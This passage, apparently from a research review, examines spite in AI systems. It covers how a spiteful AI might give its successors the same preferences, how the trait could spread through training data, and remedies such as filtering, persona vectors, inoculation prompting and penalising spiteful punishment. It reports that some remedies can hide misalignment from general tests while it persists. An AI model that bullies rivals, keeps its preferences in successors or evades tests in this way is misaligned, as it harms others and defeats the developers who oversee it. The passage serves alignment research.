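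Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025) set out the reasoning in *A Case for Model Persona Research* and also give reasons why the approach may fail. Very intensive training for results might override any character, and future systems may have characters unlike anything in human psychology. They call the approach a bet that the first powerful systems will resemble today's.

### Would a spiteful AI pass the trait on?

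Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because agents generally try to keep them. An AI that values its rivals' losses has a reason to build successors that share this preference, because they will go on causing such losses.

How spiteful an AI system makes its successors may depend on who can see the trait. In the market with two firms and a price of 12 − Q, suppose firm 2 is selfish and firm 1 can choose the spite weight of the successor that will run it. If firm 2 cannot see that weight, firm 1 does best by giving the successor its own weight. If firm 2 can see the weight and responds to it, even a selfish firm would choose a successor with a weight of 1, and one with a weight of 1/3 would choose about 1.67. Spite could then begin with a selfish parent or grow from one generation to the next.

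Several things could stop a spiteful AI from passing its spite on to its successors. It would have to control what they want, which human developers cannot yet do reliably for their own systems. A grudge against one offender would give it no reason to create a successor that is hostile to everyone. And if its hostility is a character it plays in response to certain prompts, rather than a goal, it may never plan to preserve that hostility. Warncke, Riché and Tan (2026) note in *Concrete Research Ideas on AI Personas* that emergently misaligned models are typically less coherent than the models they came from.

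Spite could also pass to later systems unintentionally, because developers train new models partly on text that older ones wrote. Warncke and his co-authors ask whether training one model on another's output can transmit a strange behaviour that the output does not directly show. If it can, removing hostile passages would not be enough to stop spite from passing on. But they think it is rather hard to give a model a robust new character, so a limited amount of such text may only strengthen characters the model has already learned.

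### Remedies and the risk of exploitation

The simplest remedy is to select systems for absolute rather than relative performance, which removes the saboteur's advantage in the example of paired contests. But spite can still raise a system's absolute score by serving as a commitment. In the game of pressing and yielding, the first bullies scored 4 almost every time, so a developer who rewarded the highest absolute score would select them too. Macé and colleagues therefore also suggest removing games like Chicken from training, replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, and rewarding systems for benefiting others. They would keep contests that serve safety, such as debates between two AI systems that are meant to help people judge the answer. Developers are unlikely to accept any of these changes if they make systems much less capable, and Macé and colleagues agree that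 somebody still has to show that they would not.

Filtering can remove vengeful examples from the data a system learns to imitate, but this has limits. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different early training data, including one with filtered data and one with extra material about alignment. Some behaved much better than others at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets. Fine-tuning data probably needs the closest inspection. Vetter and colleagues found that human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while artificial question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did. Persona vectors could help with this inspection, and the Anthropic researchers propose using them to flag suspicious datasets before training.

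Another method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, in the hope that the model will connect the behaviour with the instruction and not with its own character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that people can still draw the behaviour out of such models. In one study, the method made 2 of 6 models more willing to misbehave on request. *Knowingly Wrong* cites evidence that this and two other remedies can hide misalignment from general tests while leaving it in place for prompts that resemble the original training. A system that learned spite in one kind of conflict could therefore pass every general test and still act spitefully in similar conflicts.

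Punishment is harder to fix, because an AI that never punishes anyone cannot deter cheats. Macé and colleagues want systems to punish to deter, not out of a desire to see the offender suffer. They suggest searching for situations that provoke conflict and penalising spiteful responses. Developers could also force occasional breaches during training, so that a system that threatens endless punishment has to carry out the threat and suffer the resulting losses. Taylor suggests that training a model to resist exploitation may make it more punitive.

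The main objection to reducing spite is that rivals may offer worse deals to an AI they see as less spiteful. Macé and colleagues doubt that rivals would react much. They also reply that their remedies matter most when alignment has failed, in which case the AI that gets the worse deal is not working for humans anyway. They think reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

Their second reply is weaker for a developer who applies the remedies and then succeeds in aligning the system, because humans would bear the loss. By the reasoning of the first reply, an AI loses little by giving up spite if rivals hardly react to it, but in that case spite is also unlikely to have arisen as a commitment device. Both the danger and the objection are strongest among agents that can inspect each other. Such agents may be able to commit themselves in ways that don't require a wish to harm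 anyone, such as enforceable contracts or a fixed policy of refusing bad offers.

*Sadism and s-risks from first principles* suggests reducing sadism but keeping some spite, so that others cannot bully the system. This would be difficult if the traits tend to occur together. When Lulla and colleagues trained models to be Machiavellian, the models also began to report pleasure in other people's pain. A developer who tried to keep some spite in an AI might likewise get sadism with it.
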